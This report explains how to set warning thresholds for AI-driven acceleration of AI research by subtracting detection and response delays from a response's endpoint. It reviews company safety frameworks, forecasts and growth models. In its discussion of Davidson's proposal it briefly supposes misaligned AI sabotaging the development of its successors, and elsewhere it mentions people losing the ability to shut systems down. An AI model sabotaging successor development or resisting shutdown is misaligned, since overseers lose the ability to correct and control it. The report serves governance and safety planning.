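# Setting warning thresholds for AI-driven acceleration by subtracting detection and response delays

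## Why a warning has to come before the danger it warns of

AI research automation is the use of AI to do AI research and development, from writing code to choosing experiments. The companies that build the most capable AI already depend on it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that AI wrote over 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. The share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures as evidence that AI is on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years.

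If automating AI R&D makes AI progress much faster, governments and companies may want to respond, perhaps with stricter oversight or by slowing the work down. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that understanding a new technology and deciding how to respond already takes years, and that these human processes may not speed up when AI progress does. A warning that arrives with the danger would then come too late to be useful. One way to set an earlier warning is to estimate when a response would no longer help, subtract the time a response takes, and work out what the measurements will show on the resulting date.

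### How AI research could speed itself up

AI systems that are good at research add to the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems that add to it again. This feedback loop is fastest with better software, because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips must first be manufactured.

Chan, Winter and colleagues make a rough estimate of how many researchers AI could stand in for. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per day. In one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens to do what would take a human expert a day. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be about ten times too high or too low. Leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will cost no more to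 run than today's models. Research might not speed up in proportion to the number of artificial researchers, because they would all have to share the same computers for their experiments.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1964 about what would follow the first smarter-than-human machine. Chan, Winter and colleagues use it for an AI-driven acceleration in which years of ordinary advances happen in months or less. This definition describes a pace, so a planner needs a way to express pace.

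### The terms, and the sum with round numbers

The speed multiple is the current rate of AI progress divided by the baseline rate, which is the rate before AI contributed much to AI research. At 2x, one year brings as much progress as two years did at the baseline rate. The baseline needs a stated reference period because the choice can greatly change the multiple. On one well-known measure, the length of task that AI can complete, the doubling time was roughly seven months at first and has been about three months since 2024. The speed multiple is already 2.3x if the earlier pace is the baseline, but 1x if the later pace is.

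The endpoint is the moment by which a response must already be in force if it is to work. The window is the calendar time from a stated starting point to that endpoint. The warning threshold is the observable level of an indicator at which the response process should start. Between the threshold and a working response lie four delays, here with invented durations:

| Stage | Starts with | Ends with | Example |
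|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation delay | the true crossing of the level | a finding that the crossing has happened | 3 months |
| Reporting delay | the finding | its arrival with someone who has authority to act | 1 month |
| Deliberation time | receipt of the finding | a decision | 3 months |
| Implementation time | the decision | the measure taking effect | 2 months |

The total delay is nine months. If the endpoint is 12 months away, the process must start by month 3, and the warning threshold is whatever the indicator will read then. (The full formula also deals with overlapping stages and adds a safety margin.)

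Suppose a forecast puts the speed multiple at 1.2x today, 1.5x in month 3, 2x in month 6, 3x in month 9 and 5x in month 12, and that a response stops working at 5x. The threshold belongs at 1.5x, because detection and response together take nine months. A planner who sets the alarm at 5x gets a working measure in month 21, nine months late. Even if the pace rises no further, those nine months contain nearly four years of progress at the pace before AI sped it up. An alarm at 3x still produces a measure six months late.

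A well-placed threshold is crossed when very little seems to be wrong. A reading of 1.5x is not alarming in itself and could be a measurement error, so anyone who acts on it is relying on the forecast behind it. Faster institutions can wait for clearer evidence. If the four stages took six months instead of nine, the process could wait until month 6 and a reading of 2x, which is easier to tell from noise.

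### Who would set a threshold

A company can set a warning threshold for itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Each company would adopt "common limits", based partly on how well its raw models compress text, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Reaching a limit before meeting the milestone would therefore put the company's own work on hold. Companies see the evidence first, so their delays could be the shortest, but a company that holds back alone risks losing ground to its rivals.

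Governments could bind every company in their jurisdiction. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest that governments consider safety conditions for continued development, limits on how far capabilities may rise within a given period, and options to pause particular AI research workloads in data centers. But governments can only react to what they know about, and Chan, Winter and colleagues say that current mandatory reporting rules either cover the internal use of AI for research poorly or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

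An outside evaluator usually has no power to stop anything, so when its threshold is crossed, it reports a finding and someone else has to act on it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced Anthropic's plans to embed evaluators from several organizations, who would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the pace of automation. The nonprofit evaluator METR has since tried something close to this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's evaluators could freely share their highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. An official who relies on the public version therefore sees the conclusions without most of the evidence behind them.

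The response can stop short of a halt. People in the field now speak of "pacing", which here means deliberately limiting the speed of AI research automation once a stated condition is met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, proposes that governments identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Crossing a threshold would trigger incentives to move computing power and staff to spreading existing AI or to research that makes further automation safer. According to IFP, AI could still improve much faster under this system than it does today.

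### Why the question is practical in late 2026

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its signatories include Pachocki, Kaplan and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. A few days later, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories. The signatories wrote that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, that nobody can predict exactly how much this will accelerate progress, and that society may need the option to buy time. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

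The letter asks for preparation, not a slowdown now, as the blogger thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An early count that thezvi reproduced put the signatories at about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though senior people were heavily represented. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI added that acceleration may at some point be "so high" that the world will need to pace it, but neither the letter nor OpenAI's endorsement gives a number, an indicator or a date for that point. In its review of the letter, IFP asked how much time policymakers would have to make decisions if capabilities keep growing exponentially.

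The white paper by Chan, Winter and colleagues followed on September 28. Its 22 authors include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Pachocki and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. They expect progress during an intelligence explosion to move faster than normal policymaking, so they want governments to prepare measures in advance and activate them as evidence comes in. They don't yet specify what would trigger those measures. They ask companies to report data that would help detect the onset of an explosion, but they say in a note that defining an explosion precisely "is tricky" and leave it for future work.

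They also list four reasons why an explosion may not happen, and the evidence on these is uneven. The first is diminishing returns. As researchers use up the easy ideas, the same progress takes more and more labor. The authors think this would probably not prevent an explosion, based on limited data and simplified models.

The second constraint is a shortage of computing power and data. Researchers need computers to test ideas. Nobody yet knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but if they must, the available figures suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion in AI progress. After 2028, the supply of internet text is on course to be too small to sustain even the current pace of progress. Models can generate their own practice material in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answers, but this may work less well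 in a field like biology.

Third, some tasks may resist automation and delay all the rest. The evidence against this worry is indirect, and the authors have no data on which tasks those would be. Fourth, some steps take a long time. A large training run can last three months or more, and although developers can improve an existing model without starting over, it is unclear how much they can improve it that way.

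According to the paper, the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion, though newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Experts disagree, and new data may not settle it

Many informed people expect something much less dramatic. The fullest record of the disagreement is *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), which covers a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, with participants from AI companies, government, academia and civil society. It reports that those with strong views fell into two camps. One expected rapid progress to very advanced AI, while the other expected slower progress and an early plateau, with AI still short of human performance in at least some key areas.

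The camps disagree about how research works. Those who expect explosive growth think AI will automate a growing share of the work, turning a 20% productivity gain into 10x, then 100x. A second camp expects the same automation but thinks each advance will yield too little to drive the next, so the acceleration will die out. Others expect the remaining human tasks to limit the overall pace, or expect progress to keep creating tasks that only people can do.

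People who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who doubt it can usually explain away each other's evidence. When models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, skeptics saw a limit on the models' general intelligence, while believers saw clumsy software that someone would soon fix. When AI takes over more research tasks, believers see momentum, while skeptics reply that these were the easy tasks and the real obstacles are still ahead. Toner and colleagues conclude that new data may not resolve the dispute, and that an explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out. Workshop participants nevertheless broadly agreed that such scenarios are possible and justify preparation now.

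The newer evidence is also inconclusive. IFP reports that Anthropic's recent Mythos models are on a new, steeper trend on the company's own benchmarks, while the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent speedup as of August 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write for METR that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. *What "RSI" means* (Scribner, 2026) describes unnamed critics who think the companies' milestones mostly reflect the automation of coding.

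This disagreement makes it hard to set a threshold, because explosive growth and a fizzle look much the same early on, which is when the warning has to come once the delays are subtracted. IFP hopes that concrete thresholds could let the camps compromise, since they disagree about how far automation will go and a rule takes effect only if it goes that far. This works well for a threshold of 5x, because a skeptic who expects a plateau at 2x can accept the rule and expect it never to take effect. It works badly for a threshold of 1.5x, which would be crossed even if the skeptic is right. Slower institutions need a lower threshold, which is harder to get a skeptic to accept.

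## Choosing the point the response must beat

The warning threshold is the endpoint minus the delays, so a planner who puts the endpoint six months too late will also set the threshold six months too late, even with perfect estimates of the delays. The obvious candidates for the endpoint are a stated speed multiple such as 3x, the full automation of AI research, and the last moment at which a given response still works.

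A speed multiple is easy to state, but it doesn't specify what goes wrong at that speed or how long the speed lasts. One month at 5x brings five months of baseline progress, while a year at 2x brings two years. If the worry is that AI will gain some dangerous capability, the slower case may be the worse one. A multiple makes more sense when the worry is about a process that runs on a fixed schedule. If a company tests its models every six months, there are six months of baseline progress between tests at 1x and two and a half years of it at 5x.

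Much of the acceleration could come before full automation, the more definite-sounding point that modelers often start from. Tom Davidson (2025), in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress*, estimated that tripling the pace of software progress would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of research tasks. People could still be doing the rest, perhaps for years, while software improved at three times its old pace. Full automation could also arrive without much acceleration if experiments have to wait for scarce computing power.

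The method needs the last moment at which a response still works, because it aims to have the response in force by then. A speed-up multiple or a degree of automation can stand in for that moment, but only if someone has argued that the response stops working at that level.

### Different responses expire at different times

A security upgrade meant to stop thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, must be in force before the first model worth stealing exists, because nobody can recall a stolen copy. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) warns that the theft of a model that substantially accelerates AI research could have lasting effects on society's ability to govern powerful AI.

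A pause can come later and still work, because it stops further progress from whatever level AI has reached. It fails once someone outside the pause can carry on alone, or once people can no longer reliably shut the systems down. Restricting only one model may also do little to slow a company's research as a whole. In August 2026, OpenAI found early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on that model. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing power going to Astra-class training fell by 59% the following week, but other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power.

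An international agreement works only while countries can check on each other. Davidson points out that an AI company can currently rule out extremely rapid progress at a rival because it can see roughly how much computing power the rival has. Fast software progress would remove that check, since better algorithms and data are hard to observe from outside. An agreement that relies on counting chips would therefore have to be in place before software alone can drive rapid progress. Such agreements are still only proposals. In *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, OpenAI calls for shared international standards on evaluation and reporting.

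Failing to respond before one endpoint can also make another arrive sooner. Davidson warns that if a reckless government stole the weights, a global pause could become extremely difficult to coordinate.

The invented forecast from the previous section shows how much the choice of failure point matters. The failure points below are also invented, and every response takes effect nine months after the first crossing.

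| Response | Stops working at | Endpoint | Latest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security upgrade | 2x | month 6 | three months ago |
| International agreement | 3x | month 9 | today |
| Pause | 5x | month 12 | month 3 |

A planner who used the pause's endpoint for every response would be too late for the security upgrade. In practice, the delays would also differ, and an agreement between governments would probably take the longest.

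### Davidson's danger level and warning level

Davidson's March 2025 proposal is one of the few to give numbers for both a danger and its warning. He sets the danger level at AI that could make a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress here means everything that improves AI without more computing power, such as better training algorithms, prompts and tools.

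He measures part of this by the computing power that a company needs to train a model of a given ability. Suppose that requirement halves every 12 months. At three times the pace it halves every four months, so a year contains three halvings:

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8

After a year at triple the old pace, the company needs an eighth of the computing power for the same result, so it gets 2³ = 8 times as much out of its existing hardware. The yearly gain at the old pace was twofold, so tripling the speed quadruples the gain. At double the old pace, the requirement would halve every six months, for a fourfold yearly gain.

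Davidson compares the eightfold gain to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a single year with no extra training compute. He finds the eightfold gain more frightening because it would start from AI that is already extremely capable. Prompting, fine-tuning and running costs would also improve three times as fast, and the pace might become much higher soon after reaching 3x.

His warning level is a 2x speedup, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. A company that observes this should pause development unless it already has strong protections, including security that can keep out a well-resourced state and outside sign-off on high-stakes decisions. Because progress might jump past 2x with little notice, he adds a second warning sign: AI that can do many research tasks on its own. The test for this only has to make it very implausible that an AI that fails it could triple the pace of progress, so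 it doesn't have to measure the speedup.

In this report's terms, 3x is the endpoint for the protections and 2x is a warning threshold. But Davidson mostly gives reasons to think that 3x is dangerous, and these don't establish that each protection would still work if it arrived just before 3x. Misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from its developers') might sabotage the development of its successors, and he expects that threat to begin well before AI speeds up research significantly, so monitoring for sabotage needs an earlier endpoint.

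He also does not convert the gap between 2x and 3x into time. In the invented forecast, the gap lasts three months, which may be enough for a company to pause its own training but is far too short for a nine-month government process. He published the proposal as a rough research note and is less confident than usual in its methods and conclusions.

A planner who uses Davidson's 3x also has to convert it, because it applies to software alone, while the speed multiple covers all AI progress. If software and hardware had each supplied half of baseline progress, and hardware kept its old pace, 3x on software would be only 2x overall.

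### Are the companies' thresholds endpoints or warnings?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, and it has two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher "a highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", compared with 2024. It reaches "Critical" when it can recursively improve itself, which OpenAI equates with "fully automated AI R&D". Either of two indicators is enough for Critical:

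- The leading indicator is "a superhuman research-scientist agent".
- The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, in "1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024", kept up "sustainably for several months".

OpenAI wants to have made significant progress by High on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. High therefore serves as a warning threshold for safeguards that must be ready by Critical.

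OpenAI's rule is to halt further development at Critical until it has specified what safeguards would be good enough. Critical is therefore the trigger for the halt, and the endpoint is a later moment that OpenAI has not stated. OpenAI's reasoning suggests there may not be much time between the two, since it describes Critical as acceleration so great that its current oversight could no longer identify and deal with new risks.

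According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This practice brings the trigger forward. The threshold definitions may soon change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because models were approaching or reaching its Critical levels.

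Google DeepMind comes closer to the subtraction method. Its framework, last updated in April 2026, has two "critical capability levels" for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when developers' use of it to speed up AI development has resulted in "AI progress substantially accelerating from historical rates." It reaches the automation level when it could take over all the work of any Google research team that tries to make AI more capable, at roughly comparable total cost.

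Each of these has a lower "alert threshold", which is meant to show that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Google DeepMind calls the gap between the two a "safety buffer" and says it may test more often or move the alert threshold if progress makes the buffer too small. This method subtracts a delay from the critical level, but the only delay mentioned in the definition is the wait until the next assessment. Google DeepMind doesn't give the buffer's length or say whether it leaves time to decide and act.

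The acceleration level would be a poor endpoint for a response meant to prevent acceleration, because a model can reach it only after acceleration has happened. The company also does not quantify "substantially". Although Google DeepMind (2025) described applying protections before models reach critical levels, the 2026 framework allows the company to choose the specific protections once a model reaches one. If it waits until then, some of the work that the alert was supposed to leave time for would start only at the critical level.

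Neither level appears to be close. In October 2026 the forecasting service FutureSearch reported that Google DeepMind lists both as not reached for its Gemini 4 Argon model. FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance of a reported alert crossing before the end of 2027.

These gaps are common across the industry. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against standards from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities could appear unexpectedly. They also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like a pause. Planners therefore can't count on companies taking those steps.

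### Does OpenAI's Critical level come too late?

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* (May 2026) argues that both of OpenAI's indicators come too late. It says that waiting until a superhuman research agent exists leaves no time to act, and that the lagging indicator would allow roughly three years of progress before it triggered.

The critic reads "several months" as six and assumes that the pace jumps straight from 1x to 5x and stays there. The total is then 6 × 5 = 30 months, or two and a half years. Half a year of that would have happened anyway, so the acceleration adds two years. A total of three years requires a gradual build-up, such as two months at an average of 3x before the pace reaches 5x, but the critic assumes an immediate jump. If "several" means three months, the total is 15 months.

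The complaint still holds after the correction. In OpenAI's example, a generational improvement takes four weeks at the Critical pace, so about six generations of models would be produced in the six months before the lagging indicator was met. Delaying a security upgrade until then would leave those generations exposed to theft.

The amount of progress before an alarm is a poor measure of how late it comes, though. Davidson's 2x warning comes after three years' worth of software progress in 18 months, which is more than OpenAI's rule allows on the critic's reading. The two thresholds differ in how much progress happens during the response. Over a nine-month response, 2x brings another year and a half of baseline progress and 5x brings nearly four years. This difference is a better argument for a lower threshold, such as the twofold one that the critic notes Anthropic used.

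The difference between the two numbers may also be larger than it looks, because OpenAI compares with the pace of progress in 2024 and Davidson with the pace in 2020–23. Measured by the length of task that AI can complete, progress since 2024 has been 2.3 times as fast as in the earlier period, so 5x on OpenAI's baseline is nearly 12x on Davidson's.

The best defense of OpenAI's lagging measure is that it avoids false alarms. Davidson makes a similar case for measuring over long periods, which makes people less likely to mistake a lucky run for a real change. A mistaken halt would be expensive, and people would be slower to believe the next alarm.

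The critic's own evidence strengthens this reply. The critic also complains that nobody can measure the pace of progress well, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI for one part of that progress, efficiency gains in the first stage of training. The estimate has a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Read as a halving time for compute requirements, that range is so wide that a company that now measured a halving time of six months couldn't tell whether its pace had more than doubled or had slowed. High multiples are much easier to tell from noise. A measurement of two months, for example, would be a clear acceleration from any starting point in the range.

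That is a good reason to delay a long and costly halt, but it doesn't justify ignoring an early, uncertain signal. A company can respond with a cheaper measure, such as the temporary pause Davidson suggests, while it investigates whether AI caused the speedup and whether the speedup will last. It could then use OpenAI's lagging indicator to confirm an alarm already raised by another signal.

OpenAI's leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, is supposed to give early warning. A company might discover such an agent in testing, before it has accelerated anything, so one critic is too quick to dismiss the indicator. But OpenAI has published no test for such an agent, so outsiders can't tell how much notice the indicator would give.

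The critic would replace both indicators with a halt once AI succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two months. Because this threshold is a level of ability, not a rate, confirming it would not take months of observation, although METR, which produces the measure, has found that such abilities are getting harder to test. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for a leading AI conference. The critic concedes that the figure is somewhat arbitrary, and gives no reason to think a halt would still work at that level.

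## Estimating how long the window is

A model of AI progress produces a curve of how fast AI is improving, or how capable it is, at each future date. To estimate the window, a planner marks its start and end on the curve and counts the months between them. Choosing the curve is the hard part, because well-informed forecasters disagree by more than a decade.

A forecast may cover either of two periods. In the first, AI takes over more and more research tasks while people do the rest. The second begins once AI can do all of them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, distinguishes them because full automation could arrive soon without setting off an explosion. The mathematics mostly describes the second period, while most dated forecasts describe the first. A window from today to an explosion must include both, but many responses stop working before the first period ends.

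### The simplest model of runaway progress

Let S be the efficiency of AI software, so that when S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) starts from an equation that economists use for technological progress in general:

dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labor and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's efforts. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

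Once AI does all the research, the amount of labor is the number of chips, C, times the efficiency of the software running on them, so L = C × S. If C stays fixed, all the constants combine into a single k:

dS/dt = k × S^(1+m), where m = λ − β

So m is the returns to research effort minus the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, k × S^m. If m is positive, better software makes software improve faster.

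Setting S = 1 at the start makes k equal to the starting growth rate, g0. Integrating then gives the time needed to reach any level of S:

t = (1 − S^(−m)) / (m × g0)

For positive m, S^(−m) shrinks toward zero as S grows, so the time to reach any level of S never exceeds 1/(m × g0). S would therefore pass every finite level by that date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* says that probably no one in the field expects this to happen literally. Some limit will make the equation fail before that date, but it could first fit well across a huge range of capabilities.

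Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, which is a growth rate of ln 2, or about 0.69 a year. If full automation makes progress five times as fast, g0 is about 3.47 a year. The results, in months after full automation, are:

| m | Runaway | Pace doubles again, from 5x to 10x | Software becomes 32 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
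| 0.2 | 17 | 8.7 | 8.7 |
| 0 | never | never | 12 |
| −0.2 | never | never | 17 |

The pace always doubles halfway to the runaway date, so a planner whose window ends at a chosen speed multiple has much less time than the runaway formula gives. At m = 0, progress stays at 5x indefinitely. At m = −0.2, AI labor can't keep up with the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the pace falls from 5x to 2.5x over 17 months.

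The last column matters most if the endpoint is a dangerous level of capability. A 32-fold gain takes five years at the baseline rate but only 17 months in the fizzle scenario, because progress starts out so fast. A planner could therefore have little time even if skeptics are right that there will be no explosion.

### Is m positive?

Nobody can measure m directly, but past data provide some evidence of its sign. When software improves at a steady rate while research effort grows, the extra effort must be just offsetting the extra difficulty. In the equation, λ times the growth rate of effort then equals β times the growth rate of software. If software grew faster than effort, λ must be larger than β, and m is positive.

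Eth and Davidson made this comparison in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), using the number of human researchers as a proxy for effort, and found that software had probably grown faster. They conclude that the first AI able to automate all AI research could plausibly produce dramatically more advanced systems "within months", even without more chips.

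The data leave considerable uncertainty. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of software progress ranging from about threefold to tenfold a year. Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year. If effort tripled every year, a tenfold gain in software would mean that software grew about twice as fast as effort (ln 10 / ln 3 = 2.1). A threefold gain would mean that both grew at the same rate, so m = 0.

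Even a precisely known ratio does not determine the length of the window. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the ratio is 1.2, m is 0.1, and the runaway comes after 35 months. If λ = 0.3 and β = 0.25, the ratio is still 1.2, but m is 0.05 and the runaway comes after 69 months. The past data can therefore support the claim that an explosion would happen without showing whether it would take three years or six.

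### Limited chips and long training runs

The simple model assumes that extra AI researchers are useful even without extra chips for experiments. But experiments are a large part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024, and final training runs used the other 10%.

Suppose labor and experiments matter equally and the number of experiments can't grow. The exponent on labor, λ, is then halved. With λ = 0.9 and β = 0.4, m was 0.5 and the runaway took 7 months. Halving λ reduces m to 0.05, and the runaway takes almost six years. With a slightly larger β, there would be no runaway.

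Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. If that requirement falls as fast as the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, λ recovers completely. This argument may not hold if the important experiments have to be about as large as the biggest training runs. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how well labor can replace experimental computing power was inconclusive.

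They also describe how progress could spurt and then stall. In their example, training depends on two processes that each use half the chips, and AI is good at improving only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's chip use to zero, training would still need half the chips. Progress would look explosive for a while and then slow to the pace of the other process.

Training time is a different kind of limit. The equation assumes that software improves continuously, with each small gain feeding into further research immediately, but a gain must first be built into a working model. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls the time each round of improvement takes the generation time. It shows that a true runaway, in which capabilities reach infinity by a finite date, requires the generation time to shrink rapidly toward zero. If the generation time has a fixed minimum, capabilities can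 still grow faster than exponentially.

The 3.5-month runaway in the table has room for only one three-month training run, so a planner shouldn't take that figure literally. But Eth and Davidson expect more efficient algorithms to shorten the runs. A planner also can't rely on the generation time for protection if the next model could reach the endpoint.

Both limits matter most late in an explosion, when progress would otherwise be fastest, so they can prevent a runaway and still leave the time to 10x, or to a 32-fold gain, nearly unchanged. Chips won't stay fixed, however, and Eth and Davidson note that additional hardware would make an explosion more likely than their calculation implies.

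### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether current AI is enough for what they call self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would keep speeding up with no growth in staff or chips. They multiply three effects: how much software improves when research effort rises, how much effort rises when AI gets more capable, and how much more capable AI gets when software improves. If the product is greater than 1, each round of improvement is larger than the last.

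They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's overall score for AI models. By their calculation, acceleration sustains itself if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the figure since the launch of coding agents is 9%, and it has been rising. Research productivity doubles every five points at 15% and every eight points at 9%.

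So in September 2026 their answer was "not yet". They don't turn that answer into a date. In a 2026 research note for METR, two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

In November METR reported that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Davidson took this as evidence that a gain in capability adds much more research labor than he had thought, which suggests that the 9% may now be too low. He changed his mind much less about whether labor can replace experiments. He argues that a doubling of the pace without a shortage of computing power rules out the strongest bottleneck theories, but that the shortage could still come a little later. Some algorithms may also work only at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't find them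 without larger training runs. He still considers an explosion "far from inevitable".

### Forecasts with dates

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI, and ten "superforecasters", who have excellent records at prediction but no special knowledge of AI. It asked whether any two-year period before 2029 would bring as much growth in "effective compute" as the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be a 3x acceleration. Effective compute combines computing power with better algorithms, so using twice as many chips and algorithms that need half as many gives a fourfold gain.

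The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. When asked to imagine that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the superforecasters raised their median to 18% and the experts raised theirs to 20.5%. Most experts thought the probability of a threefold acceleration would rise above 50% only if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers.

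The study calls its results suggestive because the sample was small and some answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It also asked about an average over two years, so a year at 1x followed by a year at 5x would count, but a jump to 5x in the second half of 2028 would not, even though a slow response could come too late.

Later forecasts focus on when AI will automate research. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) uses deliberately conservative assumptions. Its median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of its simulations, research output increases 300- to 3,000-fold by 2035. So even a cautious model that puts automation years away can project very rapid growth afterward.

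The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* pushed back its forecast date for the full automation of coding by three to five years, largely because the team had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up research before that point. Eleven months later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the dates earlier.

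The team's main milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were the most aggressive on the team, gave this a 50% chance before 2029. By November 10, everyone on the team expected it in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

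They reached these views partly by extending several trends:

| Method | Date of superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations that match METR's finding | February 2027 (median) |
| Trend in AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Trend in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in the share of research tasks that AI does at Anthropic | late 2027 |
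| Trend in how much faster Anthropic's staff say AI makes them | mid-2028 |

These methods agree fairly well, but they aren't independent, because most rely on data from one company and several use the same METR finding. The first method gives later dates if its simulations must match the smaller acceleration (about 1.2x) that the team thinks AI was providing in May.

The team's forecasting record is a reason to keep the range wide. The team now infers from METR's report an AI speedup of at least 1.7x in November, but in August even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave that less than a 4% chance. Ryan Greenblatt, another close observer of AI progress, also expected less, predicting 1.15x to 1.3x for this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

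### Cotra's one-year extrapolation

The shortest calculation with a date comes from Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the Anthropic assessment. Cotra (2026) begins *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* by estimating that if AI has doubled the overall pace, researchers must be working about ten times faster.

AI improves through better software and larger training runs, and AIs that do research speed up only the software. If each used to supply half of progress and training runs keep growing at their old rate, software has to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress: (3 + 1) / 2 = 2. If software supplied two-thirds, it has to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

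Software progress in turn depends on both labor and experiments. Cotra assumes they are equally important, so without more experiments, software progress rises with the square root of labor. Tripling progress then takes 3² = 9 times the labor, and doubling it takes 4 times.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The number of human researchers is growing no faster than before, so AI has to provide increasing help to hold the new pace. Cotra raises her estimate to about 10x for this reason, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about 12x. She compares 10x to giving researchers ten working days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would not have the same effect, because they would get in each other's way.

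The tenfold figure depends on assuming that labor and experiments matter equally. A threefold software speedup would need only about 5x the labor if labor had two-thirds of the weight, but 27x if it had one-third. Lifland and colleagues also warn that people may overstate how much AI helps them.

Cotra's date doesn't depend on the tenfold figure, though. In a passage that Häggström (2026) quotes in *Crunch time is now more than ever*, she reasons that about one year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to doubling the pace. If the next doubling needs the same amount of progress, it will take six months, because progress is now twice as fast. The one after that takes three months, and the next takes six weeks:

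6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 12 months

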